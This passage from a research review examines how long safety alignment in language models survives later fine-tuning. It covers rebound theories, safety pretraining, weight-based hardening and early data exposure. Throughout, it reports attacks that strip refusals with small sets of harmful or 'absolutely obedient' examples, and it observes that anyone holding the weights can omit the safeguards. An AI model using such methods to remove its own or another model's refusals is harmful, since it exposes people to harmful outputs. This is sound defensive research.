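| 196 | 53.2% | 16.7% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 20.0% |

With 196 numbers, the model got 87% of its average gain from full training. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B needed 252 numbers to get about 80% of its gain.

These updates are small in how many numbers are trained, while the ones Mukherjee and colleagues measured are small in how many weights change. Each of the 13 numbers scales a fixed pattern spread over many weight matrices, so adjusting one of them changes a great many weights slightly. Ordinary RL changes a minority of the weights, but describing those changes takes almost as many independent directions as the matrices allow. In four models, the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The number of weights an update changes therefore doesn't determine how complex the update is.

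SFT can also teach reasoning with a small update. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They used a rank-1 LoRA, the simplest kind, with less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the full model. It achieved 73–90% of the improvement from full SFT on three tests. As with other distilled models, the compute-intensive search had already happened in R1's RL run.

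### Staying close to the starting model

A small change to the weights could still alter a model's outputs a great deal. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore measured the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one on the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, with either RL or SFT, and then checked its older abilities on unrelated tests. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, RL left the older abilities almost intact, while SFT damaged them.

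One experiment examined the reason with a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. RL rewards every even answer, so the network can keep giving the ones it already favors. SFT trains it to copy particular labels, even if it would rarely have given them otherwise.

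A curve based on KL divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed labels that solved the digit task with the least possible divergence, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL therefore forgets less because it stays closer to the starting model, which it tends to do without any explicit penalty for drifting.

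This helps explain how a long RL run can leave most of a model's other behaviour unchanged. The experiment measured how well earlier abilities survive new training, so it doesn't show whether the behaviour RL teaches would last.

### More compute, and what it does to behaviour

RL can do more than strengthen a model's existing preferences. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models (5 million to 1 billion weights) from scratch on chess, where they could control every stage of training. The models learned first from human games, then from written-out lines of possible moves, and finally from RL on puzzles, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

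On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it more often promoted correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also strengthened more wrong moves. If RL had merely sharpened the model's preferences, raising all the original probabilities to the same power and rescaling them would have reproduced the result. That rule fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied widely between positions.

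Shen and colleagues then modelled performance R after RL as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where L is the model's error in predicting games after pretraining, N is its number of weights, T is its number of pretraining tokens, C is the RL compute, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, g, so a hundredfold increase adds only twice as much as a tenfold one. The rule holds only before performance levels off.

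Longer pretraining lowered L and raised g, so the models began RL from a better position and gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. With RL held constant, longer pretraining lowers the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, yet in these experiments it made RL more effective, which goes against the simple reading that a lower ratio means a weaker effect. The result concerns skill, though, and the researchers didn't test how well the new behaviour would survive later training.

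The weight measurements make the ratio look even less informative. R1-Zero's RL ran for more than 8,000 steps and generated 5.3 million responses, whereas DPO on Tülu 3 8B needed no new responses during training. The RL run probably used well over a hundred times as much compute, but it changed 14% of the weights, while DPO changed 19%. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero is some 80 times larger, and larger models tend to show sparser updates. But compute can also grow much faster than the change it produces because a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the response.

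### A small change need not be fragile

It would be easy to conclude that RL also leaves alignment shallow, because it changes so little. This doesn't follow, and a short calculation shows why. Let u be the gradient of a model's tendency to refuse with respect to its weights, and let δ be the change that later fine-tuning makes to those weights. For small changes, the tendency to refuse shifts by about

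u · δ = |u| |δ| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. The number of weights that safety training originally changed doesn't appear in this expression. What matters is how sensitive refusal is, how far the later training moves the weights, and whether it moves them in a direction that affects refusal.

In a model with 8 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between u and a random direction is typically about 0.00001, so a random change to the weights would almost always move them very little along u. Fine-tuning isn't random, however. Guo and colleagues' harmless examples did damage because they taught the model to answer whatever it was asked, which weakens refusal even when none of the requests is harmful. Fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to refusal might leave an equally small post-training change intact.

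Some evidence suggests that separate RL runs can avoid interfering with each other in this way. *Sparsity Curse* compared the updates from two RL-trained models layer by layer and found them nearly at right angles. Mukherjee and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. These findings are compatible because two runs can adjust the same weight in unrelated ways. However, updates at right angles can still interfere because each layer's output depends on the layers before it.

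Results from Shenfeld and colleagues also count against judging durability by the size of an update. They tried several measures of how training changed the weights, including the magnitude and sparsity of the change, but none predicted how much the model forgot as consistently as the divergence in its outputs did. If the same holds for alignment, whether it lasts would depend more on how far later training moves the model's behaviour than on how many weights the safety training changed.

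To test directly whether the size of the change in the weights predicts how deep alignment goes, researchers could train two copies of a model to refuse equally well, training all the weights in one and only a few hundred parameters in the other. They would then give both copies the same harmless fine-tuning. If the second copy still refused as often as the first, the size of the change would be a poor guide to depth.

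## Theory and experiments that vary the amount of alignment training

The amount of alignment training might predict how long alignment lasts better than the size of the weight change does. Ji and colleagues offer the strongest theoretical case for this. In their theorem, the relative size of the pretraining and alignment datasets is the deciding factor, and in their experiments, models with more pretraining lost their alignment faster. Other researchers have varied the amount of alignment training and reached different conclusions.

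### Why the smaller dataset should give way first

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts a dataset well can be used to store it in little space. The model's loss on a dataset is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token, so a lower loss means better compression.

They picture the responses in a dataset as a branching tree, in which each branch is weighted by how often responses follow it. A model of limited size can learn the tree only down to a certain depth. If it trains on several datasets, the best weight for each branch is an average over the datasets, with larger datasets counting for more.

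Let L₁ be the loss on the pretraining data, L₂ the loss on the alignment data, and k the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. Training on both together minimises

k · L₁ + L₂.

The factor k in the theorem then follows from a general property of minimums. At the lowest point of a valley the ground is level, so a tiny step in any direction hardly changes the height. In the same way, a tiny change to the trained model hardly changes this total, so any change in L₂ must cancel out k times the change in L₁:

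ΔL₂ ≈ −k · ΔL₁.

If a company adds a little data of its own, the model shifts slightly, and its fit to the alignment data changes k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both and the weaker one stretches further.

With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1.5 billion tokens of alignment data, k is 10,000. If the company's data raises the loss on the alignment data by 0.1, the loss on the pretraining data changes by only 0.00001. Doubling the alignment data would halve k to 5,000, and doubling the pretraining data would raise it to 20,000. If all the alignment training is a single pass of SFT, k is the inverse of the ratio of alignment compute to pretraining compute, so on this theory that ratio is what matters.

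### What the theorem leaves out

The minus sign in the equation is a problem for the published theorem. Ji and colleagues have the fit to both datasets moving in the same direction, but at a joint minimum, one fit must improve slightly if the other gets worse. Their proof drops a term as large as the result it calculates. They also define their measure of fit so that higher values are better, then interpret higher values as worse. The factor of k remains after these errors are corrected, but the theorem doesn't establish that alignment will get worse.

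Whether the fit to the alignment data improves or worsens depends on what the new data contains. It worsens if the new responses are, on average, rarer in the alignment data than in the model's own output, and improves if they are more common there. Datasets of a thousand polite refusals and a thousand bomb recipes are the same size, so they enter the theorem in the same way, but they move the model in opposite directions.

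A larger problem is that the theorem treats all the data as one mixture and ignores the order of training. If 5% of the replies to harmful requests in the pretraining data were refusals, compared with 100% in the alignment data, the average with k at 10,000 would be 5.01%. Under the theorem, alignment would then have almost no effect. Real chat models refuse nearly all such requests because the alignment data comes last and moves the model far from the average.

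Late attacks are also far more powerful than the mixture can account for. Yang and colleagues undid about 100,000 examples of safety training with 100 harmful ones. In a mixture where k is 10,000, adding a thousandth as much data as the alignment set could raise the loss on the alignment data by at most 0.0000001. The theorem gives the relative size of two changes, but both would be far too small to explain the results of removal studies.

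One possible reply is that most pretraining text has nothing to do with harmful requests, so the relevant k is much smaller. If only one pretraining token in a million is relevant to answering them, 15 trillion tokens contain 15 million such tokens, a hundredth of the alignment data. That would explain why alignment works at all, but it would also remove the reason to expect pretraining to outweigh alignment training. The proof would no longer apply, because it requires k to be much larger than 1.

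For the same reason, the theorem gives no result when post-training is about as large as pretraining. It also measures data instead of compute, so training on the same alignment examples three times triples the compute but leaves k unchanged.

### The rebound experiments

To test the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. They then fine-tuned each version on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers and used a separate model to score the safety of the fine-tuned models' answers. They ran a parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews.

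The models that saw more safe answers started out safer, but the unsafe training made them lose their safety faster and end up less safe. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues call the steep part rebound. In their view, a model with more alignment training has moved further from its pretrained behaviour, so it returns faster, like a spring stretched further.

The theorem doesn't predict this effect of extra alignment data. More alignment data lowers k, which should make alignment fade more slowly relative to pretraining. In the two-spring comparison, a larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring and should stretch less. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of a pull towards the pretrained model but goes against the rule that a dataset's influence on the model grows with its size.

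The experiments on pretraining fit the theorem better. Ji and colleagues repeated the test on versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. With more pretraining, the initial decline was faster and the later decline was slower. Using film reviews, they found the same trend between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens. This is close to a direct test of the ratio, because pretraining grew while the alignment training stayed the same. However, all the versions come from one training run, so anything else that changed during the run could also have caused the trend.

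Rebound also grew with model size in Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It still appeared when the researchers used DPO for the second stage, and when they reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The reversed experiment suggests that rebound isn't specific to models trained to behave well.

The researchers also saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backwards). The training loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist alignment. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, so the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

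### A rival explanation of rebound

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains rebound with a theory that starts from what SFT does at each step and doesn't refer to the size of the pretraining data. Each step raises the score of the token in the training example and lowers the score of every possible token in proportion to its current probability, so the answers a model is most sure of lose the most.

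Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version of the theory, each training step changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) · [F − S·N₊ + (1 − S)·N₋].

F measures how far the new data favours aligned answers over others. N₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different aligned answers, given that the model produces one of them, and N₋ is the same sum for the other answers. For example, N₊ is 1 if a model always refuses in the same words, and 0.1 if it is equally likely to give any of ten refusals.

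The last two terms in the brackets are the rebound. For a model that gives aligned answers 90% of the time and has an N₋ of 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 with one stock refusal but only −0.08 with ten equally likely refusals. Alignment should therefore fade faster after training on a narrow set of safety examples than after training on a varied set of the same size. If S is close to zero, the rebound is positive, so badly behaved models should rebound too.

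Huang and colleagues tested this on base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, after briefly fine-tuning them to follow instructions. They trained the models to be safe, then trained them on unsafe answers. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. The same happened in reverse, when they trained models on misaligned answers first and ordinary ones afterwards.

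They also made four versions of the safety data, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower data started out equally safe but lost their safety faster, whether they were then trained on unsafe data or on Alpaca, the set of harmless tasks. The ratio can't explain this difference, because it came from how varied the answers were.

The length of the safety training did affect recovery. The researchers first reversed the training until the models were about as unsafe as at the start, then gave them the safety data again. Models with a longer first round of safety training relearned faster. This could help explain why so few examples restored refusals in several removal studies. Worryingly, models that had once learned misaligned behaviour also relearned it faster.

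These results contradict Ji and colleagues, who found that extra alignment training speeds up the return to pretrained behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that it makes no difference to the return but helps with relearning. Both studies used SFT on small datasets. Huang and colleagues also tested only the general pattern their theory predicts, since they couldn't measure N₊ and the other quantities directly in a large model.

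### More safety data and refusals that last longer

In some experiments, extra safety data clearly helps. Perin, Chen and colleagues (*LoX*, 2025) used DPO to train versions of Llama 2 7B for safety on between 22,500 and 65,600 preference examples. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it with 100 harmful requests.

| Safety examples | ASR before mathematics | ASR after mathematics | Main safety directions retained |
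|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0% | 53% | 39% |
| 32,800 | 0% | 32% | 45% |
| 45,000 | 1% | 36% | 46% |
| 65,600 | 0% | 15% | 56% |

All four versions looked equally safe before the mathematics training. The last column tracks the ten strongest directions of DPO's weight change, comparing their share of the total weight change after the mathematics training with their share before it. The models that kept more of this share also tended to stay safer.

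The size of the effect is uncertain. The table uses the figures from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 33% instead of 53% for the smallest safety set, and a separate comparison gives 47% for the smallest set and 11% for the largest. With 100 requests, chance alone could easily move a result by several percentage points. The largest safety set still did much better than the smallest in every version of the figures.

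Extra data helped less consistently when Perin and colleagues changed the model or the later training. One of their tests used ten examples that teach a model to be "absolutely obedient".

| Model | Later training | ASR with 22,500 safety examples | ASR with 65,600 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics | 47% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 69% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B | Ten examples of obedience | 69% | 84% |
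| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | Ten examples of obedience | 48% | 37% |

More safety data helped in four of six cases. The obedience figures are averages of three runs that sometimes differed widely. For Mistral with the larger safety set, the runs gave 68%, 0% and 42%.

The researchers then made refusals last longer without any further training. They took the weight change from safety training, ΔW, kept only its few strongest directions, and added an enlarged copy of that part to the model:

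W_new = W_base + ΔW + α · P(ΔW),

where P keeps the strongest directions and α sets how much to add. For the Llama model with 65,600 safety examples, they used six directions and an α of 1.25. After fine-tuning on Dolly, another set of harmless tasks, the ASR was 7%, compared with 52% without the change. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it was 9% instead of 63%.

The calculation uses almost no compute, so the model's compute ratio barely changed while its refusals became much harder to remove. The alteration also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, before any later fine-tuning. But when the researchers doubled the learning rate (the size of each training step) for the mathematics training, the altered model did no better than the original.

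### How much of the benefit survives

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) included a model trained without safety examples, which most removal studies lack. They trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with up to 7,774 safe answers to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each version in several ways and measured how often it gave harmful answers. The smaller safety sets in the table are random samples of the full one.

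| Later training | No safety examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 100 harmless lists | 79.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Alpaca | 55.3% | 56.3% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Summaries of conversations | 55.7% | 48.7% | 36.7% | 29.7% |

The model without safety examples shows how harmful a model would be after the same later training if it had never learned to refuse. Compared with that model, the full safety set lowered the rate of harmful answers by 60 percentage points before any later training. The reduction shrank to 26 points (43% of the original) after training on summaries, and to 11 points (19%) after training on the 100 harmful examples.

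With the smallest safety set, much less of the benefit remained. The original benefit was about 42 points, of which 7 remained after training on the summaries and none after training on Alpaca or the harmful examples. A larger safety set therefore produced a larger initial benefit, and a larger share of it remained.

A version with 13 billion weights also ended up safest with the full set, but smaller sets didn't always help. After training on Alpaca, it gave harmful answers to 49.7% of requests if it had seen no safety examples, 59.3% if it had seen 1,000, 53.3% if it had seen 5,000 and 38.0% if it had seen the full set.

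### Reconciling the results

After harmful training, the 7-billion-parameter model was safest when it had first been trained on 7,774 safety examples, but its safety had also fallen the most. Its share of harmful answers rose by 61 percentage points, compared with 55 points when it had been trained on 1,000 safety examples. Measuring only the fall in safety would suggest that more safety training makes alignment more fragile, while measuring the final level would suggest the opposite.

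Which safety set seems to hold up better can also depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in odds. After training on Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers rose by 29 percentage points for the full safety set and 35 for the smallest, which favors the full set. The odds of a harmful answer rose about fourteenfold for the full set and less than fivefold for the smallest, which favors the smallest. A school that wants to fine-tune a chatbot and keep it safe should care mostly about the final rate of harmful answers.

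This explains only part of the disagreement with Ji and colleagues. Their models trained on more safe examples lost safety faster and also ended up less safe, so measuring the final level of safety wouldn't reverse their conclusion.

Ji and colleagues used later training data that directly opposed the alignment training, while Perin and colleagues used mathematics in their main experiment. Extra safety data would plausibly protect a model better against training that weakens alignment by accident than against training meant to weaken it. In the Hsiung study, much more of the benefit remained after training on summaries than after training on harmful examples. Extra safety data also made Llama 2 worse in Perin and colleagues' obedience test, which attacks refusal directly. But the largest safety set still helped against Hsiung and colleagues' harmful examples, so later data that opposes the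 alignment training isn't enough on its own to make extra safety data harmful.

The training method doesn't explain the conflicting results either. Perin and colleagues used DPO for safety training and Ji and colleagues used SFT, but Hsiung and colleagues also used SFT and found that more safety data helped.

They mixed the safety examples with many ordinary conversations, so the model learned to refuse while it was learning to be an assistant, whereas Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on safe answers alone. If more examples from a single source made those answers more uniform, Huang and colleagues' theory would predict a stronger rebound. No one has tested this explanation by giving the same models each kind of safety training, followed by the same attack.

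### The content of later training

Hsiung and colleagues also varied which safety examples they used while keeping the number fixed. For each later task, they chose the safety examples whose activations were either most or least similar to those for the task. They expected similar examples to give weaker protection, because the model would learn to refuse only within a narrow range of text, and later training would then overwrite this behavior.

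The less similar examples usually protected the model better. After safety training on 5,000 examples and later training on summaries, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 70.0% of requests if the safety examples were dissimilar and 80.3% if they were similar. In the 7-billion-weight model, the gap was about 3 points, and after training on the 100 harmful examples, the similar safety examples protected it better. Part of the gap in the larger model may have existed before the later training, because its dissimilar safety sets made it safer from the start.

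Similarity and amount both mattered, but amount mattered more for the smaller model and similarity for the larger one. For the smaller model, going from 1,000 to 5,000 random safety examples cut harmful answers after the summaries by 12 points, four times the effect of similarity. For the larger model, the same increase cut them by less than 4 points, compared with 10 points for similarity.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the later data instead, fine-tuning chat models on different selections of 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly. One selection had the largest gradients, meaning each example changed the weights strongly, and another had moderate gradients.

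| Model | ASR before | ASR after middling gradients | ASR after random selection | ASR after largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

Within each row, the pretraining, the alignment training and the number of later examples are the same, so no ratio between them can explain why the examples with the largest gradients raised the ASR more than four times as much as those with middling gradients for Qwen, and seven times as much for Llama. Many of the largest-gradient examples had very short answers to questions that the chat model would have answered at length. Fitting them therefore required a large change in the model's behavior, even though nothing in them was harmful.

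This experiment also gives some support to the idea that models are pulled back towards their pretrained state. Bach and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the original base model. For Llama, it was 0.51 after training on the examples with the largest gradients and 0.68 after training on examples with mid-sized gradients, so the more damaging examples left the model closer to its pretrained state. The weights showed weaker signs of a return, in different parts of the two models. The later data thus has a large effect on how far a model drifts, and pretraining may influence the direction.

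### Longer pretraining and more sensitive models

The experiments on safety data kept pretraining the same, so tripling the safety data also tripled the ratio of alignment training to pretraining. Separating the effect of the amount of alignment training from the effect of the ratio requires models with different amounts of pretraining.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on a set of assistant conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several general tests. It did about as well as a version with half as much pretraining.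 The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At first the benefits of more pretraining outweighed the added sensitivity, but eventually more pretraining made the models worse after noise or fine-tuning.

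A simple linear network shows how this can happen. During training, such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. If someone then adds noise to the weights, learning one more pattern of strength σ changes the final loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ,

where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. Strong patterns can be worth learning because they improve predictions by more than the noise costs. Once σ falls below 2dγ², each new pattern gives the noise more to spoil than it adds.

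These results don't fit Ji and colleagues' theorem well, though both seem to count against long pretraining. In the theorem, a larger pretraining dataset makes pretrained abilities harder to disturb, but Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made them easier to disturb. If longer pretraining makes everything in a model more sensitive, refusals might also fade faster, which would match the TinyLlama experiment. The cause would then be the state of the weights, not the relative sizes of the datasets. However, Springer and colleagues measured general abilities and instruction-following, so they didn't show that this happens to refusals.

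More pretraining doesn't always make later training less effective. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, it made RL more effective. Those experiments measured how well the models learned a new skill, whereas Springer and colleagues mainly studied what models forgot while learning something else.

The sensitivity may come from the learning rate, which developers usually lower as pretraining goes on, rather than from the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, connect the learning rate to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. In simple forms of training, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cutting the rate from 0.0004 to 0.0001 raises that limit from 5,000 to 20,000, so the model can settle in a much narrower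 minimum, where the same later change to its weights raises the loss more.

Rofin and colleagues studied SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, even as the models saw more data, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

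This is still a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, so a difference in the final rate can't explain why the ones with more training were more sensitive. However, longer runs spend more steps at low rates. The learning rate could also have contributed to the TinyLlama result if it was falling between 2 and 3 trillion tokens.

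The learning rate of later training also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each until they fitted the new data equally well. Those trained with higher learning rates lost more of their general abilities. Similarly, Perin and colleagues found that a higher learning rate removed the safety protection their method had given.

Skipping the final learning rate decay could therefore produce a model that forgets less when someone fine-tunes it, even with the same number of pretraining tokens, the same alignment training and so the same compute ratio. Rofin and colleagues didn't test whether such a model would also keep its refusals for longer.

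## Experiments that move alignment training earlier

The cleanest way to test whether timing matters is to give every model the same data and change only when the model sees it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* describes such a test. The researchers pretrained small models on general web text, post-trained them on a specialist subject, and then fine-tuned them on a different subject, as a customer might. Most of the models had 135 million weights and saw about 10 billion tokens of web text.

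The experiment that isolates timing used music as the specialist subject and chemistry as the later subject. Each model trained on the same music data once. The researchers mixed none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it into pretraining and left the rest for post-training. They ran the experiment with 30 million, 150 million and 300 million tokens of music.

Models that saw more of the music early predicted music worse before the chemistry training but better after it. The researchers conclude that splitting the data between early training and post-training works best, because concentrated post-training fits a model to the subject and early exposure helps the learning last.

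This result goes against the claim that a small post-training share means shallow learning. With 300 million tokens of music, post-training uses 3% as much compute as pretraining if all the music comes late, about 1.5% if half of it comes early, and 0% if all of it does. As more of the music moves earlier, the ratio falls, but more of what the model learned from it survives later training. The total amount of music is the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the difference.

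The researchers also ran a broader comparison in which they added early exposure to full post-training. They tried many learning rates and used instruction-following data as either the specialist subject or the later one. In all four combinations, early exposure gave a better trade-off between keeping the old subject and learning the new one, and models with 1 billion weights showed a similar pattern. But they measured only how well the models predicted music, chemistry and instruction data. They didn't test values, refusals or any later training with RL.

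### Why early learning might last

The researchers explain their results with a simplified network that multiplies two layers of weights, similar to the one Springer and colleagues used to explain catastrophic overtraining. Some features of this network serve all three stages of training, while others matter only for the specialist subject. If a feature has a weight of w₁ in the first layer and w₂ in the second, its strength is w₁w₂. Training towards a target strength a changes w₁ in proportion to

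(a − w₁w₂) · w₂,

and changes w₂ in proportion to the same expression with w₁ at the end. If both weights are zero, neither can move, however useful the feature would be.

Pretraining on web text alone leaves the music features at zero. Post-training can then fit music only by adjusting features that other subjects share, and the chemistry training overwrites those adjustments. Mixing some music into pretraining avoids this. If music makes up a fraction α of the data and a feature has strength β in the music task, its effective strength in pretraining is αβ, and the network learns the feature once αβ passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and a β of 5, a 3% share of music is enough.

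Weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, so the contrast should be less sharp. The theory also assumes that the chemistry training doesn't touch the music features at all. This might be roughly true when a company fine-tunes a model on its invoices, but an attacker who trains a model to comply with harmful requests is working directly on whatever produces its refusals. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect early alignment training to survive unrelated fine-tuning, but not to survive an attack aimed at it.

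### Safety data in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals last longer when safety training starts in pretraining. They rated web text for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of it. For some versions, they had a language model rewrite harmful passages to explain the danger. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the most harmful texts into requests followed by refusals, and then turned these exchanges into essays on ethics.

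They also scattered a warning tag through harmful text, so that the model would learn to predict the tag when a passage was dangerous. A search procedure called SafeBeam uses these predictions when the model answers. It develops several possible continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models then received nearly the same instruction tuning, about a tenth of which was refusals. Afterward they all looked safe, with attack success rates (ASR) close to zero. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

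| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags | About 8% |

Post-training compute can't explain this range, because the post-training was almost the same in every row. The results are weaker evidence about timing, because the safer models received far more safety training as well as receiving it earlier. The rewritten text alone comes to about 100 billion tokens. When the researchers added the warning tags only during instruction tuning, the ASR after the mathematics training was about 30% instead of 8%, but that model had also seen far fewer tags.

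Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why pretraining on only the safest text made the model less safe. It is based on models with 135 million weights, which they trained on an artificial world of drugs and their effects. In this world, it is fine to say that a certain drug causes heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but harmful to tell someone which drug to use to cause it.

The researchers removed every harmful statement of the second kind from pretraining and then trained the model to refuse such requests. After harmless fine-tuning, it still answered 43.2% of them, because it could infer the answers by reversing what it had learned about side effects. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought the rate close to zero but reduced accuracy on ordinary medical questions from 73% to 54%. Filtering can therefore remove useful knowledge without teaching the model how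 to respond to harmful requests.

### When to begin

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety training works best when it begins at the start of pretraining, as it would if earlier and more safety training always made a model safer. The experiment used the same kinds of data, again in models with 1.7 billion weights, and each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety data from the start. Two others began with safe web text and received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining. A fourth trained only on safe web text.

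The best starting point depended on the test. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base models, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. The clearest differences again appeared after fine-tuning on school mathematics, where starting after about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because it depends on the model having learned very reliably which text should get a warning tag.

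The researchers also attacked the models with prompts optimised by an algorithm. With SafeBeam, the models that started after 20% or 60% resisted these prompts much better than the one that started at the beginning. Without SafeBeam, the starting point made no noticeable difference. The best starting point for surviving fine-tuning can therefore differ from the best one for resisting prompts.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that start later also see less safety data. The model that started after 60% had half as many tokens left as the one that started after 20%. But the amount of data doesn't seem to be all that mattered, because the model that started at the beginning saw the most and often didn't do best. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts first, so that safety training has something to build on.

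### Accidental and deliberate removal

Li and colleagues also trained larger models to check their own text. They split 100 billion tokens of web text into passages of up to about 100 words and inserted a safety label after each one. Safe passages got the word "Safe", while unsafe ones got "Unsafe", the type of harm, and a marker that ends the text. A model that learns this pattern should label its own answer as it writes and stop if the answer becomes unsafe. They then post-trained the models on answers in the same format.

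To see what pretraining contributed, the researchers compared this model with one that learned to write the verdicts only in post-training. The model with early training caught 91% of unsafe responses, and the other caught 80%. Both stayed safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics. But as fine-tuning on harmful answers continued, the model without early training quickly stopped writing verdicts, while the other kept writing them. The model with early training was also harder to break with prompts at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

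These fine-tuning results depend on the developer mixing about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and adding a token to the prompt that makes the model begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after the mathematics training, and from 7% to 79.5% after training on harmful answers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out both measures.

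The researchers also attacked the model from *Safety Pretraining*. It had held up well after fine-tuning on mathematics, but fine-tuning on harmful answers raised its attack success rate above 75%, and SafeBeam lowered this only to somewhere above 60%. This fits the theory of early exposure. Safety training during pretraining protects against accidental damage, but so far it has done little to stop someone who controls the weights and wants to undo it.

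### Documents about how AIs behave

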